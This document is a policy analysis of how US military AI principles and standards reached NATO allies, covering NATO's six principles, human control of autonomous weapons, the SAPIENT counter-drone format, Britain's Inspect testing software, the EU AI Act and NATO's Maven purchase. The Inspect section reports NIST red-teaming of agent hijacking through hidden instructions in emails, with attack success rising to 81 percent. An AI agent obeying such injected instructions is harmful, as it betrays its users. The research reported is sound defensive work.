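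The directive applies only to the Pentagon, but it can affect an ally that buys American weapons. For example, American engineers must give operators clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off, and a foreign buyer normally gets the same controls. The buyer's weapon also lacks any features the engineers left out because the directive did not require them.

### Five American principles and six NATO ones

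The American principles cover all military AI, including software unrelated to weapons. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, began work on them in July 2018. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021), a study of allied views by Zoe Stanley-Lockman of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the fifteen-month process, which included public consultations, expert roundtables, a tabletop exercise and a classified session to look for weaknesses in the board's ideas. Officials from "close partner nations" took part in some of this work, so allies had a chance to comment before there was an American text to copy. The board recommended five principles in October 2019, and the Pentagon adopted them with small changes in February 2020.

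That September, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center held the first meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense. Thirteen countries attended: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the United States. Only seven were NATO members at the time. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore had joined the partnership by May 2021. According to The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility*, the Pentagon called the first meeting to "socialize" its ethical principles and coordinate policy, and the talks later moved on to specific uses of AI. The center also listed "shaping norms around democratic values" among its three aims for work with other countries, according to Stanley-Lockman's companion study, *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021).

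NATO had begun considering the subject before the Pentagon had its own AI principles. In 2018 General Denis Mercier, the French officer who then led the command responsible for NATO's modernisation, told its senior leaders that legal, ethical and political differences over new technology could "endanger our capacity to operate together". In October 2021 the allies' defence ministers endorsed an AI strategy containing six principles of responsible use. According to NATO, the principles were based on "Allied approaches" and on work in international forums.

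| US principle, 2020 | NATO principle, 2021 | What NATO changed |
|---|---|---|
| No separate principle | **Lawfulness:** AI must comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, "as applicable" | Added the principle |
| **Responsible:** personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | **Responsibility and accountability:** the same phrase, plus "clear human responsibility" | Added accountability |
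| **Traceable:** relevant personnel understand the technology, and its methods and data sources are "transparent and auditable" | **Explainability and traceability:** AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO or the member state | Added explainability, dropped "auditable" |
| **Reliable:** AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", with tests of safety, security and effectiveness throughout its life | **Reliability:** AI has "explicit, well-defined use cases", with tests of safety, security and robustness throughout its life | Replaced effectiveness with robustness, mentioned certification |
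| **Governable:** people can detect and avoid unintended consequences and can disengage or deactivate the system | **Governability:** the same abilities, plus "appropriate human-machine interaction" | Added human-machine interaction |
| **Equitable:** the department takes "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" | **Bias mitigation:** developers and users take "proactive steps" to minimise it, including in data sets | Changed the name, added data sets |

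Each American principle has a counterpart in NATO's list, often with the same key phrase. Lawfulness is the only wholly new heading. American policy already required forces to obey the law of war, but NATO's principle also names human rights law. Most European allies answer to the European Court of Human Rights, which has applied human rights law to some of their military operations abroad, while the United States has usually taken a narrower view of how far that law applies. The principle's phrase "as applicable" lets both sides keep their positions.

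A traceable system has records of its data and design that an investigator can follow afterwards. An explainable system also lets its user understand why it produced a particular result, such as why it marked one truck as a missile launcher but not the one beside it. Large neural networks are much easier to document than to explain. Under NATO's text, an application need only be "appropriately" understandable, so each ally can decide how much explanation is enough.

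### Transfer or convergence

The wording suggests that NATO's principles came from Washington. Several governments could easily agree that military AI needs testing, but they would be unlikely to all describe this as testing within "explicit, well-defined" uses over the whole life cycle. NATO's drafters almost certainly had the American text in front of them.

The Americans also had little competition. When Stanley-Lockman published her study in August 2021, two months before the NATO strategy, the United States was the only country that had formally adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. She thought some smaller allies were probably waiting for a multilateral position before forming their own. NATO's strategy refers to "some Allies" that already had national principles, but she had counted only one. Büthe and Mattli found a similar advantage in civil standards bodies, where early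 participants shape the draft.

However, the allies' own documents suggest they already agreed with most of the principles. France published its military AI strategy in September 2019, five months before the Pentagon adopted its principles. The French wanted robust and secure systems without a "black-box" effect, and they wanted humans to remain responsible for what was done. They planned to assess each AI function during design and set higher thresholds of safety, security and explainability for the more critical ones. These plans were more concrete than anything in NATO's later text.

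The other three governments had done less, but their work was similar. In 2020 Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, published a short, voluntary guide for contractors. Under "consent" it covered ethics, legality and the government's appetite for risk, and under "confidence" it covered matters such as safety and security. Canada's defence research agency had a framework for spotting ethical problems in any new military technology, with headings that included law, safety, accountability, privacy and trust. TNO, a Dutch research organisation, had reported on the risks of error, overdependence and loss of control. The Dutch defence ministry had also sent an exchange officer to the Pentagon's AI center to work on responsible AI, so Dutch views had probably mixed with American ones by then.

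The national documents also show what the allies might have written on their own. The French strategy treats control of algorithms and data as a matter of sovereignty and objects to a Chinese and American "stranglehold" on AI. Under that approach, France could accept or reject a model based on where it comes from and who may inspect it. Canada paid more attention to privacy, and its defence department was subject to civilian rules on automated decisions. NATO's principles mention neither sovereignty nor privacy, and neither does the American list. Apart from the wording itself, this shared omission is the best evidence of transfer. But a text that needs every ally's agreement tends to lose whatever only one or two of them want, even if no ally dominates.

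Europeans may have had more influence on NATO's changes, which added lawfulness and explainability and replaced "effectiveness" with "robustness". In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission had written that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and had treated explainability as part of transparency. Before the NATO strategy, CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European policy, had recommended that the alliance take its principles from the Pentagon, the EU and others. No published drafting record shows who proposed which word, so the resemblance to the expert group's wording may be a coincidence.

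The allies probably borrowed much of the language but already held most of the views. The principles do poorly on the test of whether a shared system has carried a norm. France would have wanted something different on sovereignty, but the rest of the text contains little that any of the four governments had opposed. The principles also don't make other choices difficult. Under the NATO strategy they do not supersede national commitments, and France could still insist on inspecting a foreign model. Britain's own list, published in June 2022, begins with human-centricity, which means weighing an AI system's effects on people and has no direct equivalent in either earlier list.

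In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding and was meant for states well beyond US alliances. A revised version in November set out ten measures, and more than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands. Most of the measures closely follow the American principles, including those on well-defined uses and on deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. But the measure on bias uses NATO's phrase "proactive steps". The final version dropped the February version's request that states keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

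### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control"

The allies have argued much longer over how to describe the human's part in using an autonomous weapon. The United States uses the phrase from its 2012 directive. Article 36, a British campaign group, popularized the main alternative, "meaningful human control", from 2013, and governments took it up in talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Dutch government was among those that accepted it.

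American officials object that "control" suggests steering a weapon by hand, which is impossible when a ship has seconds to stop a salvo of missiles. They also say that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation, and that a machine that reliably carries out its commander's intention may do less harm than a tired operator. Critics reply that "appropriate" sets no minimum. An official could decide that the appropriate amount of judgment for some function is none, and an ally would have no agreed text to cite in objecting. The same complaint applies to "meaningful", which no treaty defines either.

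The difference is easier to see with an example. Suppose a munition can circle over 100 square kilometres for two hours and dive on any air defence radar it detects. It has no data link, so nobody can contact it after launch.

Under the American directive, this munition would need both rounds of senior approval because it attacks without further human action and fits none of the exemptions. It could pass both. The commander would use judgment before the launch by deciding that hostile radars were probably in the area and civilians were probably not near them. Tests would have to show that the munition recognises radars and stops searching when its time is up. Nobody would have to see a particular radar before the munition hit it. The Pentagon's principle of governability would be harder to meet because it calls for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The designers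 would have to argue that the munition could deactivate itself, perhaps by ditching when its sensor readings made no sense.

Whether the munition meets the standard of "meaningful human control" depends on who is interpreting the phrase. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, which would require someone to have current information about each radar and its surroundings and enough time to intervene. The munition would fail, because an enemy crew could park the radar beside a hospital after the launch and nobody could call off the attack. In 2015 a Dutch government advisory body took the wider view that people could exercise meaningful control earlier, when they choose the target type, the area and the weapon, if they understand well how the weapon behaves. The munition might then pass, perhaps with a smaller search area.

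| Question about the munition | US directive | Control over each attack | Control over the wider process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone assess each radar before the strike? | No | Yes | No |
| Must someone be able to call off the strike in flight? | Not in every case | Yes | Not if the limits on area and time are tight enough |
| Could this version pass? | Yes, with senior approval | No | Possibly |

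Two governments that both use "meaningful human control" could therefore disagree about this munition, and one of them could agree with Washington. The phrase a state uses matters less than the stage at which it requires a person to decide. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is closer to the American wording. The French defence ministry's ethics committee stressed that humans must keep the capacity to decide and must not rely too much on the technology. Germany's governing parties went further and wrote a ban on lethal autonomous weapons into their coalition agreement.

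NATO's 2021 strategy uses neither phrase. It refers instead to "clear human responsibility" and "appropriate human-machine interaction", which nobody had reason to oppose. The Political Declaration's final measures also omit both phrases and call for personnel to exercise "appropriate care". NATO's research organisation has been less cautious. In 2020 it set up a working group on designing AI-based systems for "meaningful human control", and the group suggested applying the idea to intelligence, planning and decision support as well as weapons.

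That suggestion matters for shared targeting platforms because the American directive covers weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to software that only recommends targets to a person, although the five ethical principles still do. If people must have meaningful control over decision support, an ally could ask whether an officer who receives a hundred recommendations an hour is really deciding anything. The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could support the same question, but the directive would not require anyone to answer it.

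The allies' positions also differ in what they require engineers to build. If the munition has a data link and a screen for examining each target, an American commander may let it attack alone and a Dutch one may insist on looking first. If the designers leave out the link to save weight or make the munition harder to jam, only the looser rule is workable. A supplier that builds to the looser rule can thus commit its customers to it without intending to. Building to the stricter rule is less of a problem, since a state that wants less control can usually switch off the approval step if it has access to the settings.

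### Whether the principles bind anyone

In the strategy, the allies and NATO "commit" to ensuring that their AI applications follow the six principles. This is a political promise, with no court, inspector or penalty to enforce it. The strategy did not go through the STANAG process, so there are no reservations to show which allies had doubts. Stanley-Lockman describes NATO as a non-regulatory body whose particular contribution could be standardisation. The principle of lawfulness refers to law that binds the allies with or without NATO's principles.

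The principles are also too general to settle most disputes. If an imagery program gives an 80 percent probability that a truck is a missile launcher, one ally's officer might order a strike while another's wants a second source first. Both could say they used "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The National Interest article argues that responsible use in a coalition depends on commanders' choices like this one, and that allies often discover their disagreements only after fighting has started. It recommends a common glossary of AI terms as a first step.

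NATO tried to make its principles more precise by creating a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, and published the board's founding summary in October 2022 (NATO, 2022). Each member state nominates one person from government, academia, industry or civil society. The board's main product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO's own bodies would have to comply with it "once issued", and their project leaders would periodically assess their own work against the principles. Allies could adopt the board's tools if they wished. The board also had to make sure that its work did not "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

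NATO described the planned certificate as a "process standard", which covers how people work without setting a performance level for the product. A developer might have to document the training data, run certain tests and provide a way to shut the system down. The certificate would not necessarily show how often the system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. It would probably not specify who must approve a strike either, so two allies with opposite rules on human approval could both earn it.

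The board first met on 7 February 2023, with representatives from Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the alliance. NATO announced that the standard would be ready by the end of that year and would turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", particularly on governability, traceability and reliability. These are the principles engineers can test most easily. The announcement did not mention specific checks for lawfulness or human responsibility, where the allies' laws and views differ more.

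The deadline seems to have passed without a standard. In her May 2024 presentation *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, Mimi Nguyen, an adviser at NATO headquarters, still described turning the principles into standards, assessments and toolkits as the board's task. She also warned that the technology was developing faster than rules and standards. NATO's revised AI strategy followed in July at the Washington summit. It kept the six principles, took account of generative AI, and called for a network of facilities that could test whether a system follows the principles. But NATO said it still had to develop "a baseline recommendation of best practices" for testing and certifying AI.

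More than two years later, the timeline on NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of work on the certification standard in 2023 but not its completion. NATO has not published the standard's contents, and there is no public record of any AI system being certified under it. NATO may have a finished version for internal use, since it has kept at least one related tool private. The board still exists, and NATO still calls it the focal point for responsible AI.

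That tool is a version of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an interactive checklist that guides officials through the laws, ethics and good practice relevant to an AI project. The Pentagon published its own version in November 2023. About a year later Matthew Johnson, who ran the department's responsible AI work, told a conference that his team had developed a NATO version with the alliance. "That's based on our version," he said, although the team had matched it to NATO's principles, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. Johnson had also seen the toolkit from the start as a way to promote American values on AI abroad.

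A checklist could spread American practice more effectively than the principles did. NATO's principle of traceability doesn't specify which records a developer must keep, but a checklist has to. If the questions come from Washington, an official in Rome or Oslo who answers them will keep the records that the Pentagon considers important, even if the Italian or Norwegian ministry would have chosen others. It is hard to judge how far this has gone without seeing the NATO edition or knowing who uses it. The Pentagon's questions may also be good ones that the allies would have asked anyway.

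Johnson hoped that allies would eventually accept each other's certificates. If another country had already certified a model by a process aligned with the American one, he said, the Pentagon might not have to repeat the work. This would give allies a practical reason to copy the American process, because a small country with its own demanding procedure might have to pay for two sets of tests. Stanley-Lockman had proposed using US test agreements with other countries to put ethical principles into practice through testing, and to work toward common test standards. The United States has these agreements with eleven countries, including Canada, France, the Netherlands and the UK, and under each one the partners can use each other's facilities at cost. Her approach is more balanced because an ally that ran some of the tests would have more influence over what "reliable" means.

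Any government can still change its own policy, as the United States did in 2026 when it began to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their products. NATO's principles did not oblige the United States to consult its allies first.

NATO has been firmer about connecting to its networks. Its digital strategy of January 2026 sets out principles for the alliance's information systems. Member states are normally only encouraged to follow them, but any state that joins a federated network for a NATO-led operation must do so. One of them is that NATO will promote and accelerate the use of AI "with consideration for" the six principles of responsible use. So even a state that must follow the digital strategy to connect is obliged only to consider the principles on AI. The requirements on data formats and security are much more definite, and a technician can check whether a state has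 met them before letting it onto the network.

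## Standards written by smaller partners

The United States wrote the first texts on autonomous weapons and military AI principles, which helps explain why NATO's wording resembles the American wording. Its allies have sometimes written first on more technical matters. Britain designed the message format that NATO has chosen for connecting counter-drone sensors, and American testers use the British government's software to test AI models. European standards bodies are writing standards for the EU's civilian AI law, which American companies must follow when they sell in Europe.

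### A British format for counter-drone systems

An airbase needs several kinds of sensor to spot small drones, since birds can look like drones on radar and cameras work poorly in fog. The sensors often come from different companies and use different data formats, so each new purchase needs software to connect it. Britain's Ministry of Defence developed SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology) to avoid this. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body, published the format in July 2023 as BSI Flex 335, which is free to download. It sets the "structure, format and content" of the messages (BSI, 2023).

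A SAPIENT system consists of edge nodes and a fusion node that combines their reports. Edge nodes are sensors or effectors, which are devices that act against a drone, such as jammers and interceptors. A new radar first sends a registration message listing what it can detect and which commands it accepts. It then reports its own status and the objects it detects, giving each object's position and probable type with a confidence level. The fusion node can send the radar a task, such as looking at a certain spot or reporting only above a higher threshold, which the radar accepts or rejects. Edge nodes also make some choices themselves, such as which way to look and whether to zoom in, according to sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026).

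Suppose the radar reports a small drone two kilometres to the north with 60 percent confidence. The fusion node tasks a camera to look there, the camera reports a drone with 90 percent confidence, and the fusion node merges the reports into one track for the operator. It could then task a jammer in the same format. That message can be the same whether an officer approved it or the software sent it alone, so allies with opposite rules on human approval can both use SAPIENT.

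| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How a sensor reports a detection | The standard |
| How a sensor recognises a drone | The manufacturer, which can keep its method secret |
| Where a camera looks | The camera or the fusion node |
| How much confidence is enough to alert the operator | The fusion software's supplier or the user |
| Whether a person must approve before an effector acts | Each state |

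The design does favour automation, though. *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, a guidance page from Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, describes a system that automatically allocates "sense or effect assets" at machine speed. One of the problems it lists is that manual analysis is impossible when a rapid response is needed. A state that wants an officer to approve each engagement can add that step, but will lose some of the speed that SAPIENT exists to provide.

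Like Link 16, SAPIENT usually gives a commander a sensor's conclusion without the evidence, because its sensors analyse their own raw data and send short summaries to save bandwidth. Version 2 of the format lets users define new categories while the system is running, which is convenient for adding a device the designers didn't anticipate, such as a chemical detector. It would also let a supplier add a category such as "hostile drone", and an ally that received this label would be receiving the supplier's judgement about the drone's purpose.

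### How far NATO has adopted it

NATO tested SAPIENT in November 2021 at a trial of counter-drone systems, where it supported more than 70 connections between those systems and command software. At the September 2023 trial in the Netherlands, it linked companies' sensors to 12 command applications. Savage (2023) reported in the defence publication Janes that a year-long ratification would begin in 2024 and that 14 countries would have to approve SAPIENT before it became a STANAG.

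NATO has since chosen a weaker instrument. According to Dstl's page, the alliance will adopt SAPIENT as the basis of a STANREC, a recommendation that carries no obligation. It is unclear whether the recommendation is already in force. A catalogue of current NATO standards from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, with entries up to 17 April 2026, includes STANRECs 4865 and 4872 but not SAPIENT's number, 4869. But in June 2026 the Dutch-based company Airwayz announced that NATO's communications agency had certified its command software under STANREC 4869, according to Autonomy Global's *Airwayz Overwatch Leads Team Bravo at NATO TIE26* (2026). By August, Defence Online (2026) was treating the adoption as complete. NATO probably published the recommendation between April and August, though its agency may instead have been testing against an agreed draft.

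*Allies and industry test the latest counter-drone technology during NATO exercise* (2026), published by NATO's communications agency, NCIA, reports that about 300 people tested more than 60 systems and 40 command applications at the May 2026 trial. The main criteria were track stability, the links between sensors and command software, identification quality, and the effectiveness of the chain from detection to engagement. None of these criteria covers who authorised the engagement. Airwayz says that only a handful of command systems tasked effectors directly through SAPIENT. The company has an interest in saying so, since its own product was one of them, but if it is right, most participants were still using SAPIENT mainly to share detections.

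A recommendation can still become hard to avoid if buyers insist on it. Britain has made SAPIENT its standard for counter-drone technology, and Defence Online, a trade publication, argues that NATO's adoption of it is creating a de facto requirement across allied procurement. This is a forecast, but it relies on the mechanism Grewal describes, in which each new user of a standard makes the alternatives a little less attractive.

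American policy may help or hinder SAPIENT, the British standard. In March 2026 the Pentagon and the British defence ministry signed a declaration on common data standards for counter-drone systems. Scher (2026) writes in *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* that products entering the American military's online marketplace for these systems will have to comply. The Army secretary hoped to open the marketplace to as many as 25 countries by the summer. The U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 Marketplace strengthens allies' defense against drone threats* records Romania's admission. The announcement of the declaration does not mention SAPIENT, so the common standard may be British, American or a mixture.

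The same American task force was also buying one command system for the whole department. In a press briefing transcribed in *Joint Interagency Task Force* (Wright, 2026), Colonel Tony Lindh told industry that the fastest way to get equipment to the troops was to make it compatible with that system. SAPIENT could end up underneath such a platform. Detections would arrive in a British format, but American software would rank them and determine what the operator saw first, so Britain would have little influence over how the system behaved despite having written the standard.

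Other allied designs besides SAPIENT have entered the NATO catalogue. A STANREC on counterfeit parts lists a British defence standard among its texts, and a 2023 STANAG covers a radio waveform that a group of European states developed. The catalogue also includes American standards, such as one on inspecting deliveries before accepting them. Most of these documents deal with matters on which no government has strong moral views.

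### Inspect and the choice of tests

A test can look as technical as a message format yet depend much more on its author's view of what matters. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a civilian government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. The licence lets anyone use and change the code.

A test in Inspect is a short program with three main parts. The dataset contains samples, each with a question and usually a target answer. The solver controls how the model tackles the question, which can be in one reply or a long series of actions with tools. The scorer compares the result with the target, sometimes by having a second model grade it. For a hacking test, the sample might contain an instruction to find a password hidden on a badly protected server. The solver would give the model a command line on an isolated computer and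 a limit of 30 steps, and the scorer would check whether the model's answer contained the password. Inspect logs every step, so another team can rerun the test or find out why the model failed.

The American testing organisations METR and Epoch AI use Inspect, which METR adopted in place of its own software. The British institute also maintains a public collection of ready-made tests with partners that include Canada's Vector Institute. Its US government counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extended a Swiss research group's test of AI agents and made its version compatible with Inspect.

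That American work shows how much a test result depends on who designs the test. It studied hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them. NIST reported in January 2025 that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against the model it tested. Its staff then devised new attacks on the same model, and the best succeeded 81 percent of the time. In a further experiment on that model, they tried each attack 25 times instead of once, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. An official who saw only the 11 percent figure could reasonably have approved the model for sensitive work.

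A test's scoring rule can contain a judgement about the use of force. In an invented test with 100 photographs of missile launchers and 100 of buses, model A identifies 95 launchers but also labels 20 buses as launchers. Model B identifies 80 launchers and mislabels two buses. If the rule counts launchers found, A wins by 95 to 80. If it counts all correct labels, B wins by 178 to 175. If it treats a mislabelled bus as five times worse than a missed launcher, B wins easily. Two allies could run this test with the same software and photographs but score it differently, and so buy different models, because they disagree about how many civilians they would endanger to destroy one more launcher.

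Governments have also changed which dangers they test for without needing to change Inspect. When Britain renamed its institute, it said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that measured both their security and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

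So Inspect on its own carries very little from Britain to its users. The collection of tests carries more, because a small defence ministry with no testing staff will probably run the tests that already exist. If the collection has forty tests of hacking and none of mistaken targets, the ministry will learn a lot about the first risk and may not think to ask about the second. But it can add tests with little effort, so the difficulty condition applied to the cartridge and the F-35 is barely met here.

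### The EU's civilian standards

The EU has far more power over companies than the British institute does, because its AI Act is law. The Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. High-risk systems, such as certain ones for border control or hiring, need documentation, monitoring and human oversight. Most of these duties are general, and harmonised standards are supposed to make them specific. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

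In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025, and the committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 a draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry, and CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip some of their usual steps. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as border control, and to August 2028 for AI built into already regulated products. The EU had moved early with its law, but companies that wanted to prepare had no finished European standard to follow.

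The Act does not apply to AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The word "exclusively" matters because many firms also sell to civilian customers. Dstl's page, for instance, lists both base defence and border control as uses for SAPIENT. A company might sell a camera tower that detects people to both a border agency and an army. The border version has to keep automatic logs and let a person overrule it. The company could make a separate version for the army without these features, but one product is cheaper to build and test than two, so the army may get the logs as well.

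Civilian rules probably do reach some defence products this way, but mostly the rules that are easy to keep. Once a company has records of its training data and an orderly development process, leaving them in place takes little effort. But an army that dislikes an approval step that slows an engagement can ask for a version without it, and the Act gives the army no reason not to. Firms that sell only to defence ministries have no civilian product from which to carry anything over. The EU is therefore likely to improve the documentation of allied weapons, which helps investigators after an accident, but to have much less effect on who may decide to fire.

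### ISO/IEC and NIST

International and American bodies filled part of the gap while the Europeans were drafting. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and reports that firms are unsure which of the many frameworks to follow. Two frameworks are especially prominent. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and free, and guides an organisation through finding, measuring and dealing with risks. ISO and IEC, the civil standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 that December. It covers how an organisation manages its AI, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it.

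| | ISO/IEC | NIST | European harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the text | National members, by vote | A US agency, after public comment | European national members, at the Commission's request |
| Legal effect | None unless a law or contract refers to it | None unless a law or contract refers to it | Following it gives a presumption of compliance with EU law |
| Price | Users generally pay | Free | Users generally pay |
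| Who can change it | The members together | The US government alone | The European bodies, within the Commission's request |

A free standard that appears early attracts users abroad, who may have no say in how it is revised. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed NIST to write guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, as Faveri and colleagues recount. The Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025, and in July its AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Foreign users had no vote on what the framework should count as a risk, although they could keep using the old version.

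ISO/IEC texts are harder for one government to alter, but they have not satisfied the Europeans either. ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with risks to an organisation and its objectives, while the AI Act focuses on people's health, safety and rights. The European bodies are therefore writing their own quality management standard. The disagreement is about a norm, even though both standards cover management procedures.

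NATO can adopt these civil standards directly, and its directive prefers existing civil standards to new military ones. The Ukrainian catalogue lists a 2025 STANREC that adopts an international standard for developing software. NATO could recommend an ISO/IEC standard on AI in the same way, and the alliance would then be using a standard on which Germany and the United States had one vote each.

### When a small author can lead

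The British and European cases suggest that a smaller partner does best when it publishes early and openly, and keeps its standard narrow. SAPIENT came out while counter-drone companies were still using incompatible formats and no American product had taken over. Inspect came out when governments had only just started testing advanced models. Because both are free, a foreign user does not have to trust Britain to keep supplying them. Dstl also gives away software that companies can use to check whether their products' messages comply with SAPIENT. Britain keeps some influence, since Dstl runs the committee that discusses changes to the standard. The EU passed its law early but lost much of the benefit because its standards were late.

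Britain's .280 cartridge does not fit this explanation well. It too was early and narrow, and Britain wanted its allies to have it, but it still lost. Adopting it would have meant changing millions of American rifles and the factories that supplied their ammunition. By contrast, a company that adopts SAPIENT writes translation software and keeps its radar. Airwayz supports SAPIENT alongside three other ways of connecting. So adoption also has to cost the dominant partner little, and a narrow interface usually keeps that cost low.

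Platforms meet almost none of these conditions. They take years and a lot of money to develop, and suppliers cannot publish the whole product because they need to sell it. An ally that adopts a platform often has to retire a system of its own. Small states may still produce competing platforms, as some European companies are trying to do with targeting software, but they have to persuade allies to replace a whole system.

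A small partner's standard is easier for others to accept if it is narrow, but being narrow also limits what it can do. The United States can easily accept SAPIENT because the standard leaves it free to decide when to fire. For the same reason, Britain cannot use SAPIENT to spread its own rule on human involvement. Shared tests are more promising for a small state with strong views, because they are easy to adopt and someone still has to define what counts as failure.

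Artificial intelligence may reduce the value of a common interface. Shephard's *NATO looks for answers to overcome standards hurdles and improve procurement* reports that the alliance is considering using AI to connect different command systems, which might be faster than waiting for its standards committees. If software can translate between any two formats, fewer allies will need to agree on one. But translation will involve choices, such as whether one army's "probable" corresponds to another's "confirmed", and unlike a NATO standard, those choices may never come before the allies for ratification.

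## NATO's purchase of the Maven platform, 2025 to 2026

NATO bought the AI platform that its headquarters now share without first writing a standard. On 25 March 2025 its communications agency, NCIA, finalised a deal with the American software company Palantir for MSS NATO, a version of the Maven Smart System, which the US military already used. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement and was one of the fastest in the alliance's history. By comparison, NATO tested SAPIENT, the British counter-drone format, in November 2021 and took more than four years to make it even a recommendation.

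One reason for the speed is that NATO did not invite rival bids. Rozouvan (2025), in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, quotes a representative of SHAPE, NATO's operational headquarters in Belgium, who said the allies had agreed to buy from a single source and that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. Another official said NATO would demonstrate Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it there alongside other systems. Maven's use in nine countries is reasonable evidence that the software works, and it is also a likely example of what Grewal calls network power.

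NATO did not disclose the price, as Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* notes. The figures in articles about the purchase are for a US Army contract with Palantir. The Army awarded the five-year contract, worth $480 million, in 2024 and later raised its ceiling to almost $1.3 billion.

### The rollout

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance video. Google, the first contractor, left in 2018 after its employees protested. The Maven Smart System, a 2021 spin-off, brings classified and public data from many databases into one searchable place. A staff officer can use it to look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on an opponent or social media reports of local unrest.

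NATO first used its version of Maven in an exercise in May 2025. That August more than 100 people trained on it at the alliance's exercise centre in Norway, in one course for general users and another for developers (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025). By March 2026 SHAPE had the system, as did the joint force command at Brunssum in the Netherlands, one of three that would run large operations. The command at Norfolk, Virginia, was due to receive it in April or May. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," said Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, who also warned staff to be careful about how they put data in and took it out (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*).

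Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports that staff from all 32 member states took part in an exercise that used the platform in May 2026. On 22 June the system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability, meaning it met all the requirements of the command that runs NATO's operations. Separately, a NATO security board cleared it for the alliance's classified network. The installation was still unfinished, and Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) describes the milestone as opening the way to further use in subordinate headquarters.

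Two US Army officers, Colonel Arnel David as director and Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke as chief of AI, lead the eight-person team behind the system. In *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an interview published by AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, David said that the system had more than 10,000 users and that the team would double in size within months.

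### From raw data to a decision

Software that supports targeting usually works through the seven steps in the table, and each step has at least one setting that can carry a norm. "Not stated" means that SHAPE's announcements and the team's interviews do not cover the point. NATO may have decided it, and may have published the decision elsewhere.

| Step | Setting that can hold a norm | Who sets it in MSS NATO |
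|---|---|---|
| Data intake | Which data the targeting tools may use | NATO staff, who follow the restrictions of the state that supplied the data |
| Object detection | Which target labels exist, and how confident the software must be to apply one | Not stated |
| Shared data model | What the software records about a place, vehicle or unit | NATO staff and Palantir engineers both work on the platform; who chose the categories is not stated |
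| Target nomination | What puts a target on the list, and what moves it to the top | Not stated, though NATO staff can build their own applications |
| Matching of weapons | Which weapons the software may offer, and in what order | Not stated |
| Approval | Who approves by default, and what happens if nobody responds | The customer, according to Palantir; NATO's choice is not stated |
| Record | Which actions the log keeps, and who may read it | Not stated |

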